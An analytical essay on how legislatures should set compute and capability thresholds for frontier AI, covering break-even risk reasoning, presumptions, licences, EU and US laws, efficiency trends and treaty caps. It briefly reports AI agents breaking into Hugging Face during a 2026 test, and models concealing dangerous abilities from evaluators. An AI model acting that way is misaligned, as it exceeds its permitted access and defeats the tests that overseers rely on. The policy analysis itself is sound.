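Opponents of a ban can inflate *B* just as easily, for example by crediting a forbidden AI model with a future vaccine. If *B* becomes as large as *L*, the break-even share goes back to one half. Because the break-even share depends only on the ratio of *B* to *L*, the side that exaggerates more will win unless something other than the formula limits both estimates.

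Evidence about *q* is one restraint. A regulator can count how many existing models above a proposed line turned out to be dangerous. If she finds 300 harmless models in a row, the share of dangerous ones could still be as high as 1 per cent, by the statistical rule used earlier for clean safety records. Even at 1 per cent, a ban would be justified only if *L* were more than 99 times *B*. Supporters of a ban may reply that the next models will be different. That is reasonable if recent models have begun to pass tests that earlier ones failed, but weak if the same reply would apply equally well to any new technology.

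Evidence about *L* should include an explanation of how the harm would happen. For an engineered pathogen, this should cover what the model would add to the attacker's skills, what equipment the attacker would still need, and how far the disease would probably spread before doctors contained it. If the evidence gives only a single figure for the number of deaths, readers can't see these assumptions, including the ones that experts could check.

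Legislators should also value similar harms similarly. Husak observes that governments take extraordinary precautions against risks from food additives but comparatively few against those from foods. He leaves open whether that difference is defensible. A legislature that restricts AI because of a possible pandemic should accept the same value of *L* for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. If it would not close those laboratories at the same odds, it should explain the difference or reconsider its figure.

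### Comparing a ban with a milder rule

Edwards's condition that a legislature compare a criminal law with the alternatives also affects the break-even share. If licensing would already prevent 90 per cent of the expected harm, a ban deserves credit only for the remaining tenth. With *L* at 10,000 times *B*, that raises the break-even share from about 0.01 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. One of the limits that Husak places on criminal law has a similar effect. As Duff and Marshall describe it, an offence must reach no further than its purpose requires.

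Overbreadth also does less harm when the rule is milder. American law requires travellers to declare more than $10,000 in cash when they cross the border. Bystranowski and Mungan think many of the people affected may be honest, but an honest traveller only has to fill in a form truthfully. Similarly, under a duty to register large training runs, a developer whose run is harmless would only have to register it.

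Suppose registering a model costs a laboratory $100,000, a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage, and registration would let the government prevent a tenth of that damage. Registration would be worth its cost if more than about one model in 10,000 were dangerous. A ban that prevented all the damage but cost $1 billion for each harmless model would be better than no rule only if more than about one model in 11 were dangerous.

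Adding up gains and losses also hides who bears them. A rule that costs a million users $50 each and a rule that destroys a company worth $50 million have the same total cost, but the second takes nearly everything a few people have built for the safety of others. Duff and Marshall require that the burden be reasonable for people who would have acted safely without the rule. A rule can fail that test even if its total gains exceed its total losses.

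A limit on how much a rule may burden any one person can still allow some bans. If the danger is grave enough, the state may have to close a harmless business, much as it may have to demolish a sound house to stop a fire from spreading. But the business owner has a strong claim to advance notice, a chance to ask for a narrower rule, and perhaps compensation.

### Whether legislators judge risk better

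Even with good evidence, honest people's estimates of the probability of a disaster that has never happened could differ by a factor of a hundred. If the legislature's estimate is to prevail, there should be some reason to trust it.

Fissell warns against simply assuming that legislatures judge better than individuals. Many of the same weaknesses affect both, Fissell argues, and they are often worse in legislatures, where considerations unrelated to risk also enter the debates. A fixed limit may still be justified, but its defenders must show, in each case, that the legislature judged the risk better than the people the limit restricts.

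One of Fissell's examples is the American ban on alcohol possession by people under 21. It is based on the assumptions that people who have alcohol will drink it, and that people under 21 who drink it will do so irresponsibly. Either assumption may be false in a particular case. A compute trigger is also two steps away from the harm, so a legislature needs evidence for both steps.

Some limits rest on long experience. An old New York law that Fissell cites requires people who cut ice to keep a fence around the hole until the ice is three inches thick. Legislators can ask people who have walked on three inches of ice how much weight it will bear. For the most capable AI models, legislators have to rely on forecasts, many of which come from people who want to sell the models or who already want to stop them.

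Fissell's objection is strong for decisions about a particular model, because AI companies know their own models best. It is weaker for deciding where to draw a line for the whole industry, because each company sees mainly its own models and has no special knowledge of what share of all models is dangerous. Knowing how to train a model also doesn't make anyone an expert on how hospitals would cope with an epidemic.

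The profit motive weakens the objection further. A drunk driver who overrates his skill may well be the first to die in the crash, but a company that underestimates the danger of its model may earn billions of dollars before anything goes wrong, and other people will bear most of the damage. The company also has a reason to exaggerate the benefits a limit would destroy. Legislators have their own interests, such as winning elections and attracting investment, but at least the public can vote them out.

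A legislature could partly answer Fissell by deciding which harms to prevent and letting a technical agency set the exact line. The agency would have to publish its estimates of *q* and *L*, its reasons for them, and the evidence that would change them. One drawback is that unelected officials would decide what the law forbids, and they might depend on the companies for data and for their next jobs. Even so, mistakes would be easier to find than if legislators copied a number from a campaign group or a company.

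### Letting a developer prove that its model is safe

The simplest way to catch fewer harmless systems is to exclude those that are easy to recognise, such as weather models. For harder cases, the law can presume that a system above the limit is dangerous and let the developer prove otherwise. The European Union's AI Act has a rebuttable presumption tied to training compute. A milder version leaves the decision to the court, as in Colorado, where courts may infer from a driver's alcohol level that she was impaired.

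Bystranowski and Mungan use gifts to public officials to explain how such a defence works. Bribery is hard to prove because the prosecutor has to show that the official promised something in return for a gift. The legislature could instead make it an offence to accept a gift, and let the official escape conviction by showing that she promised nothing. If neither side has any evidence about a promise, the prosecutor loses under the bribery law but wins under the new offence. This gives the official a reason to produce evidence that she can obtain more easily than the prosecutor.

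The legislature can also choose how strong that evidence must be. It might require her to raise a reasonable doubt about the bribe, to show that she is probably innocent, or to prove her innocence beyond reasonable doubt. A lower standard lets more innocent people go free, but also more guilty ones.

Bystranowski and Mungan argue that even the strictest version of the defence is usually better than none, because a few innocent people will have conclusive evidence and the guilty rarely will. This argument is weaker for frontier AI, because a developer may sincerely present excellent test results for a model that has concealed a dangerous ability. Where tests are that unreliable, a defence based on them would exempt dangerous models along with harmless ones.

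Another problem is that the developer of a model capable of causing a catastrophe would have to rebut the presumption before release, because a trial afterwards would be too late. A driver, by contrast, can make her case in court after the journey. For some models, the developer would have to rebut the presumption before training, when there are no test results to present.

According to Bystranowski and Mungan, Ferzan and her co-author Larry Alexander would always let a person accused of breaking such a limit prove that her act was harmless. But the accused would also have to show that she had given enough weight to the possibility that she might be wrong and to the value of people following rules. This second requirement would suit AI well, since it would stop a laboratory that had ignored the risk from escaping punishment just because its model turned out to be harmless.

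### Licences and the cost of getting one

A licence can settle in advance who may exceed a limit. Duff and Marshall imagine an advanced driving test that would exempt those who passed it from some ordinary limits, such as those on speed or alcohol. A licensed driver could still be guilty of dangerous driving, or of driving while actually impaired. An AI law could similarly let a developer exceed a limit after passing an independent test or submitting a convincing safety case, but still hold it liable if it then released an unreasonably dangerous model.

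Duff and Marshall raise several doubts about their own proposal. Exempting some drivers might have bad effects on the others, perhaps because they would copy a licensed driver they saw speeding. Someone would also have to run the scheme and pay for it. If the state paid, taxpayers could ask why they should fund privileges for a few good drivers. If the applicants paid, the rich could buy their way out of a restriction that still applied to everyone else.

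The last problem could be severe for AI. Suppose preparing a safety case costs $10 million. This would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run but be five times the budget of a $2 million university project. The largest companies would get most of the licences even though their models are more likely to be dangerous, while a university with a harmless model would give up.

The regulator could charge fees in proportion to the cost of training, or test models from universities and small companies for free. A short form might be enough for a narrow model whose training data an inspector can check. But taxpayers would bear more of the cost, and if the regulator had too few engineers, applicants would have to wait. A well-funded company can withstand a six-month wait more easily than a research group whose grant is about to expire.

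### Research exemptions and expiry dates

A ban on dangerous models can also block safety research. Researchers may need to build a model with a dangerous ability to learn how to detect or remove that ability, so a legislature has reason to exempt them.

Every frontier laboratory does research, so an exemption for anyone with a research purpose would cover much of the work that the ban was meant to stop. It might also have covered the OpenAI test in July 2026 that ended with AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, since the company was measuring what its models could do. A better exemption would depend on precautions, such as isolating the model, letting inspectors visit and not releasing the results of training. Small groups may not be able to afford those precautions. A shared public laboratory could help them, though it would need very good security because it would hold many dangerous models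 in one place.

Presumptions, licences and research exemptions deal with individual systems, while an expiry date addresses the possibility that the whole rule is wrong. If a limit lapses after, say, three years unless the legislature renews it, its supporters must present new evidence about the danger and about the harmless projects the limit stopped. This helps answer Fissell's doubts about legislatures, because they do not have to judge the risk correctly the first time.

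An expiry date can also reduce the harm a limit does when it catches a harmless model. If the limit forbids the model for only three years, the public loses only three years of its benefits. The developer may still lose nearly all of the model's commercial value, because few customers will want a model that is three years out of date.

A temporary limit also doesn't help if the danger is still growing when it ends. Companies could buy chips and prepare training runs for the day after it lapses, and a deadlocked legislature might let it lapse even though most members still thought it necessary. If the harm would be irreversible, a compulsory review would be safer than automatic expiry, because a missed vote would leave the limit in place. But a bad limit could then last for years, so developers would need a right to demand the review and to have the agency answer their evidence.

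## Judging limits on training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the most capable models of 2026, it is around 10²⁶. Several laws impose duties on developers whose models exceed a stated amount of training compute, and some proposed treaties would ban training runs above a set limit.

### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the number from the model's design. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, the computer does one multiplication and one addition for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations each. So, roughly,

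compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 500 billion parameters that learns from 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under 10²⁶.

An inspector can check a developer's reported training compute against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. If 25,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they perform 10¹⁹ a second, and a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations takes them about 104 days. If the developer understated the model's size, the reported training would account for only part of that time, and the developer would have to explain what the chips were doing for the rest.

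The inspector also needs to know how many bits the chips used to store each number. Older chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Vladimir Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Two identical data centres running for the same time may therefore have done very different amounts of arithmetic.

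A legislature must also decide which computation to include. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act also includes the computation used to generate artificial training data. A small model can learn a good deal from a large model's answers, so leaving out the computation used to produce those answers would greatly understate the total behind the small model. Neither count includes the computation a model uses after its release, although many models do better on hard problems when they can work on them for longer.

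Even with these complications, compute is easier to measure than danger. When the California Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that a rule will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on all three. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance, and a training run that uses 25,000 chips for more than three months is hard to hide from the companies that supply the chips and electricity. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have placed duties on compute providers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but it never became law.

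### What happens when a developer crosses the line

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Act does not forbid the developer to train or release the model.

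Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the duties apply. The Commission can also assign a model that falls below the threshold to the same class if it judges the model equally capable or influential. The European threshold is therefore not a strict per se limit, because evidence about an individual model can change its classification in either direction.

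The two-week deadline suits some developers better than others. A developer planning a large training run may know months beforehand that the run will exceed the compute threshold, and would then have to make its case before it had a finished model to test. It could describe the training data and intended uses, but could say much less about what a new general-purpose model would be able to do.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its training compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who has trained a model above it, or started to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report when releasing such a model, according to the National Law Review. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from their models, according to a separate National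 Law Review summary. All frontier developers must report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in the most urgent cases. The law firm Steptoe puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and imposes duties, including reporting incidents within 72 hours. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the two laws with a similar one in Illinois because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

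A federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), goes further. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. Developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. They would also have to give the department whatever it requested for the programme, which could include their code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

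| Rule | Line | What crossing it brings | Does it forbid anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No, and the developer can contest the classification |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Public reports and incident reports, with more for large companies | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety framework and incident reports | No |
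| S. 2938 (proposed) | 10²⁶ | Federal testing and disclosure to the government | Yes, release by a developer who has not complied |

S. 2938 would require developers to take part in the tests, but not to pass them. If a model did alarmingly well at designing weapons, a company that had cooperated could apparently release it the next day, unless another law prevented it. The testers would give the company a report on the risks and send Congress recommendations for permanent rules, but the bill would leave the decision about how to act on the evidence for later.

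None of the four rules makes it an offence merely to train a large model, so the arguments about convicting safe drivers apply to them only weakly. A developer whose harmless model exceeds one of the compute limits has to do some paperwork and testing, and the state punishes the developer only for refusing.

### Harmless models above the line

The EU and California thresholds would probably not cover the large weather model from the earlier examples. The EU's applies to general-purpose models, and California's to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. A model trained only on atmospheric measurements meets neither definition.

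Most complaints that compute limits are too broad concern smaller companies. In October 2026, a federal safety bill that Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November, he added that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, and that the costs could give richer laboratories an advantage (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

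The worry about costs is reasonable. A company with 20 employees will find it much harder to write a safety framework than one with 5,000. But a model's distance from the frontier is weak evidence about whether it is harmless. If developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2028 will be able to do more than one trained with 10²⁵ in 2026, even if it is further behind the leading models of its time. The 2028 model would be harmless only if its additional abilities were harmless, or if the public had found ways to defend itself by then. For example, hospitals might have fixed the software flaws that such a model could exploit. Sacks would need an argument of that kind to show that the compute threshold caught the wrong models.

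California limits the burden on small companies by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. This is sensible, but revenue is an even worse guide to danger than compute. A startup with $2 billion from investors and no customers could train a very capable model and face only the lighter duties.

The number of companies the law covers will also grow. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that more models could cross 10²⁶ as computing technology advances and investment continues. The guide describes this as a danger of "scope creep". That may be right, but if those models are also more capable than the ones the legislature had in mind, covering them serves the law's purpose.

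### Dangerous models below the line

A more serious weakness came to light on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) added that many had used considerably fewer. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms and argues that compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do. A colleague clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning, backslashN reported, so they are not low because they leave out the later stages of training.

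Most of the year's Claude models would therefore not count as frontier models in California, New York or under S. 2938. SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish the transparency report it requires for models above the threshold, though Anthropic could still publish one voluntarily. The strongest models may have crossed the threshold, since, as Nesov points out, "most" is compatible with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more compute. But a legislature that chose 10²⁶ operations to capture the frontier has missed part of it, and it learned this only because a company disclosed it.

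Developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. The paper put models that had taken different tests onto a single scale of ability. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes an index based on this method, explains that the method combines the trend in ability with data on how much compute each model used. A statistical analysis can then separate the gains due to larger training runs from those due to better software.

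Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and that the sixfold rate continues. The last column assumes chips as fast as those in the earlier example, rented for $2 an hour.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Above the 10²⁵ line? | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | Yes | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes | $23 million |
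| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | No | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | No | $640,000 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | No | $110,000 |

The training compute needed for the ability falls below the European threshold after about 15 months. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, this would take about 25 months, so the conclusion does not depend much on the exact rate.

The later rows of the table depend on whether the gains carry over to smaller training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many gains grow with the size of the run. In an invented example from the paper, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. The later rows may therefore be too pessimistic, because each year's discoveries would help less as the runs got smaller. If the second year brought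 a threefold gain instead of a sixfold one, the ability would take 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations after two years, which is still below the European line.

The comparison with drink-driving supports fixed limits in many other respects, but it fails here because the effect of a given blood alcohol level is stable. Eighty milligrams impairs a driver today about as much as it did when Barbara Castle proposed the limit in 1966, so Parliament could leave the number alone for half a century and it would still be tied to bad driving. For alcohol to behave like compute, drivers would have to become about six times as sensitive to it every year.

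A stationary line would miss a growing number of dangerous models, so a legislature could lower it by a factor of six each year. The line would then cover more developers each year, and by the fourth year it would cover any training run that cost more than about $110,000, which a university department or a hospital could afford. The inspector would have thousands of models to look at, most of them probably harmless, since few people want to build dangerous ones.

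Someone also needs the power to change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold by issuing a further legal act. Californian legislators considered letting the state's attorney general adjust the scope of SB 53 by regulation, but removed that power from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Instead, the Department of Technology sends the legislature recommendations every year, and the State of California's schedule of agency reports lists the first as due by 1 January 2027. The legislature would then have to pass another law to act on them. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and the law takes a year to pass, the training compute needed for a given ability falls by more than 80 per cent in that time.

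### Using compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute triggers usually accept most of these criticisms. Koessler and colleagues called compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk in 2024, when the rules were new. Even a model's ability only partly determines risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society is prepared. They therefore argued that regulators should use compute only to select models for a closer look, never to decide whether a developer may go ahead. Tests of ability should then determine what precautions the developer has to take. They praised the European rule and a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, for using compute mainly in this way.

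*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) examined the purpose of the thresholds and noted computer scientist Sara Hooker's warning that they might soon be obsolete. Kaplan's figures show that Hooker was largely right about the 10²⁶ threshold. But a somewhat outdated filter can still be useful, because missing a model matters less when there are other safeguards. For example, the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. California's SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

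A compute threshold also gives officials some warning. The first model with a new ability is usually fairly large, and smaller developers reproduce the ability later. If regulators test the large model, they have perhaps a year or two to prepare for cheaper versions, for example by telling hospitals which flaws to repair. This works only if the first model is above the threshold. If a laboratory can reach the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a regulator who tests only models above that number may learn of the ability at the same time as everyone else.

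An expert report that California commissioned before passing SB 53 criticised fixed thresholds as both too narrow and too broad. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's summary, the report favoured judging a model by what it can do, how it behaves under attack, who can use it and for what. Under this approach, a small model that helped people write malicious software would get more scrutiny than a large one that a business used to analyse its accounts. These criteria clearly describe danger better, but they can't be used to choose which models to examine, because an inspector would have to examine every model in the state to apply them.

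The best argument for keeping a compute trigger is therefore that it is a cheap way to start. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later policy, and treats the question of which companies to cover as still open. California could reasonably lower its line and make the duties lighter for the developers it newly caught. It could also add a route for models below the line, such as a duty to notify the state when any model passes a stated test. (Whether such tests are reliable enough is a separate problem.)

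### The case for a hard cap

Some people think a filter is too weak, because the tests it leads to cannot show that a model is safe. A cap on training compute avoids this problem by preventing anyone from building the model. It also prevents accidents during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold, in a coalition led by the United States and China. The two governments do not trust each other, so the draft relies on tracking AI chips to let each verify the other's compliance. A government might be able to establish that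 a rival's data centre had not run long enough to exceed the cap, whereas it could not settle a dispute about whether a rival's model was "unreasonably dangerous".

To account for gains in training efficiency, the draft would also stop research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on better training methods, as well as limiting the size of training runs. Without the research ban, the compute needed for an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train would fall below the cap of 10²⁴ in about two and a half years at the sixfold annual rate.

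The restriction on research is much harder to defend than the cap. A researcher who finds a way to train a model with less compute may want to help a hospital run one on its own computers, but the same method would help anyone else who trained a model. Banning the work would stop many harmless projects, and it would forbid people to learn something, which is a heavier burden than forbidding them to use a large number of chips. The ban is also harder to enforce, since a training method can fit on a few pages. Yet the cap would not stay effective without it. Supporters of the cap therefore have to justify both restrictions together, which requires a very grave danger and good evidence that no milder measure would contain it.

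Kaplan's disclosure has made supporters of such treaties uneasy. backslashN called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. One proposal, Plan A, would let everyone share algorithmic improvements, on the assumption that governments were monitoring every computer cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's supporters thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters may be enough to train them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier, so a pause could not last as long.

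Nesov was less pessimistic, because what matters is how much compute the *dangerous* abilities require. He guessed that if Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 had needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and newer methods were three times as efficient, a comparable model would still need about 10²⁶. These are one person's guesses about a company's secrets, but the reasoning is sound. A cap at 10²⁴ would be a hundred times lower than the compute such a model needs. Each improvement in efficiency would shrink that margin, so a cap is better seen as a temporary delay than as a permanent barrier.

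Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a different way to gain time. They would cap the share of a company's computers that can go to research on making models more capable, and leave the rest for serving customers and for safety research. Independent auditors would verify the split. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year, which they think is most likely too short to prevent disaster. They want governments to spend that year agreeing on something more durable, such as Plan A or the institute's treaty.

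A cap on the share of a company's chips used for research slows the work that makes training more efficient, without forbidding any particular model or discovery. A company that invented a more efficient training method within its permitted 15 per cent could still use it. But a company that doubled its stock of chips could also double its research, so a fixed percentage restrains growing companies less each year. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as research, because a model that learns from its conversations with customers uses the same chips to serve them and to improve.

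California may adopt a related idea. In November 2026 the governor's office announced recommendations that the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). The announcement gave no figure for the cap. If the state measured the cap in compute, it would have to count the operations a company used for recursive self-improvement, and an inspector could no longer judge compliance from the company's total chip use alone.

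## Judging limits on what a model can do

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do in tests, so it is closer to what people fear than a limit on training compute. If better methods let a small model break into hospital computers, that model would cross a threshold for hacking ability just as a large one would. However, defining and measuring an ability are both harder than counting the operations used in training.

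### Building a threshold

A complete capability threshold has five parts: a way people could be harmed, the ability a model would need to cause that harm, a test for that ability, a score on the test, and a consequence for models that reach the score.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a regulator or company decide how much risk of a particular harm it will accept, trace the steps by which a model could lead to that harm, and look for the level of ability at which the risk becomes too great.

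Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people a year try to make a nerve agent and one in 10,000 succeeds, or one success every 500 years on average. A legislature decides that a new model may add at most one success per century. The model may then raise the success rate to at most six in 10,000, because 20 × (0.0006 − 0.0001) = 0.01 additional successes a year.

The tester cannot ask volunteers to make a nerve agent, so she asks beginners to make a harmless chemical that takes similar skill. Half of them use the model and half use only a search engine. If 5 per cent of those using only a search engine succeed, the threshold for those using the model is 30 per cent, which is six times as high. If the model reaches the threshold, its developer may not release it without safeguards that withstand the tester's attempts to get around them.

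The weakest step is assuming that a sixfold improvement with the harmless chemical means the same improvement with the nerve agent. A real attacker also has to buy the ingredients without attracting attention and avoid poisoning himself, and a model that explains chemistry well may not help much with either. The model may also lead more people to attempt an attack. If the number of attackers doubled to 40, a sixfold improvement would add 2.2 successes per century, more than twice what the legislature had accepted.

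Regulators can use two thresholds instead of one. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a plant's risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. An AI law could similarly leave models with low scores alone, forbid the release of those with high scores, and have regulators hear arguments about the rest. Regulators would then need expensive individual examinations only for the models whose results are least clear.

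The line also needs a margin, because a model can improve after the test as users find better prompts, connect it to other software or train it further. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a buffer that covers a year of improvements in prompts and tools, and additional training with more than a tenth of the original compute. Once improvements use up the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case. In the example, the legislature might set the line at 15 per cent instead of 30. A wider margin restricts more models that are harmless, so any estimate of overbreadth has to account for it.

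### The lines that developers have set themselves

Most existing capability thresholds come from the companies that build the models. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set two for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it meaningfully helps novices (people with a basic technical background) create a known threat. OpenAI committed not to release such a model without adequate safeguards. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of creating a threat with laboratory equipment and no human help. Such a model would also need safeguards during development.

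OpenAI's "High" level compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline is useful because it counts the whole increase in help since then. If OpenAI instead compared each model with whatever was already on the market, a series of small improvements could make novices very dangerous without any one model adding much. But the fixed baseline does not measure what removing a particular model would achieve, so a legislature that used it would still have to ask whether novices could get the same help elsewhere.

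In May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached it.

These rules have the first two parts of a threshold and the last, but the score is much less definite. OpenAI treated a high test score as a sign that a model *may* have crossed the line, and its leaders made the decision after hearing from an internal advisory group. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A company that fears losing customers has an understandable reason for such a clause, but in a law it would let companies ignore a limit once enough others had done so.

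The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They define measurable tiers of risk by what the model can do, including at least one that it has not reached. They also allow a safety margin and may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable.

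Under the code, each company must set thresholds but largely chooses where to set them. Two companies could reach different decisions about equally capable models, and the one with stricter thresholds would be at a disadvantage. This may be a reasonable way to begin, since nobody yet knows the right thresholds, but it is a poor basis for punishment because a company could comply with the law by setting high ones. As a partial remedy, Buhl and colleagues would require a developer to show that its model falls below its thresholds and to explain why models below them are safe enough.

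### Comparing a model with a pathogen or a machine gun

A law that forbids anyone to have a model above a threshold would resemble a possession offence. The police can act against the owners of illegal weapons before they use them. Possession offences differ in how they treat people with honest purposes, and American law has examples of two approaches.

Section 175 of title 18 of the United States Code forbids developing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. It separately forbids knowingly possessing one "of a type or in a quantity" that is not reasonably justified by a "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purpose". A vaccine laboratory can therefore keep a dangerous pathogen if it needs one for its work.

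Section 922(o) of the same title forbids private individuals to possess machine guns, except those they lawfully owned before the ban took effect in 1986. A collector who keeps a newer one locked in a safe just to admire it commits the offence. Because her peaceful purpose is no defence, the rule is much more like a per se limit.

A frontier model fits neither pattern well. Section 175 works because the type and quantity of a toxin are good evidence of why someone has it. Few people would have an innocent reason to keep a litre of ricin, for example. But a vaccine researcher and a poisoner can use the same model weights, and nearly every frontier developer has a peaceful purpose, so an offence modelled on section 175 would exempt almost all of them. It would also miss much of the danger. OpenAI had a legitimate research purpose in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a thief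 who copies a model's weights could misuse them whatever the developer intended.

The machine-gun rule avoids that difficulty, but it makes a collector give up only one kind of gun. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a developer would lose every peaceful use of the model, and only a much more serious danger could justify that burden.

A better comparison is section 175b, which makes it an offence to possess certain listed pathogens and toxins without the required registration. A researcher with an excellent reason to study anthrax must still register. Regulators may accept her purpose, but they also need to know where she keeps the anthrax and who can reach it, because that determines whether anyone else gets hold of it. A similar rule could require developers of models above a capability threshold to register and maintain strong security, whatever their intentions.

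Section 175's question about justification would be more useful if asked when a model is released. A chatbot that helps customers return shoes doesn't need detailed knowledge of how to culture a pathogen. If the developer could easily have removed that knowledge, it is fair to ask why the public version still has it.

A legislature would also have to decide when a model counts as having the ability. American law defines a machine gun to include a gun that can readily be restored to automatic fire, as well as parts intended for converting an ordinary gun. A model that refuses to help with weapons, but would help after a day of retraining, is much like these. If its weights are public, everyone who downloads them also possesses the model. An offence that covered all of them would criminalize thousands of students and hobbyists, so it would make more sense to regulate the developer before publication.

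### How often a positive test would be right

A capability threshold can catch a harmless model because the test gives a false alarm. The number of false alarms depends on both how good the test is and how common dangerous models are.

Suppose that 5 per cent of models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 2,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 190 of the 1,900 harmless models. Only 90 of the 280 flagged models, or about 32 per cent, are dangerous.

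The figures in the table are invented, and each row assumes 2,000 tested models.

| Situation | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test described above | 90 | 190 | 32% | 10 |
| Models flagged once must fail a second, independent test | 81 | 19 | 81% | 19 |
| An earlier filter has raised the dangerous share to 30% | 540 | 140 | 79% | 60 |
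| Half of the dangerous models hide their ability | 45 | 190 | 19% | 55 |

The basic test would fail the majoritarian condition, since most of the models it flags are harmless. It could still satisfy the break-even rule, which would favour forbidding the flagged models if the harm from a dangerous one were a little over twice the benefit of a harmless one. That threshold is easy to meet when the possible harm is an epidemic. So a flag from the test may justify holding a model back without being a good reason to tell its developer that she probably built something dangerous.

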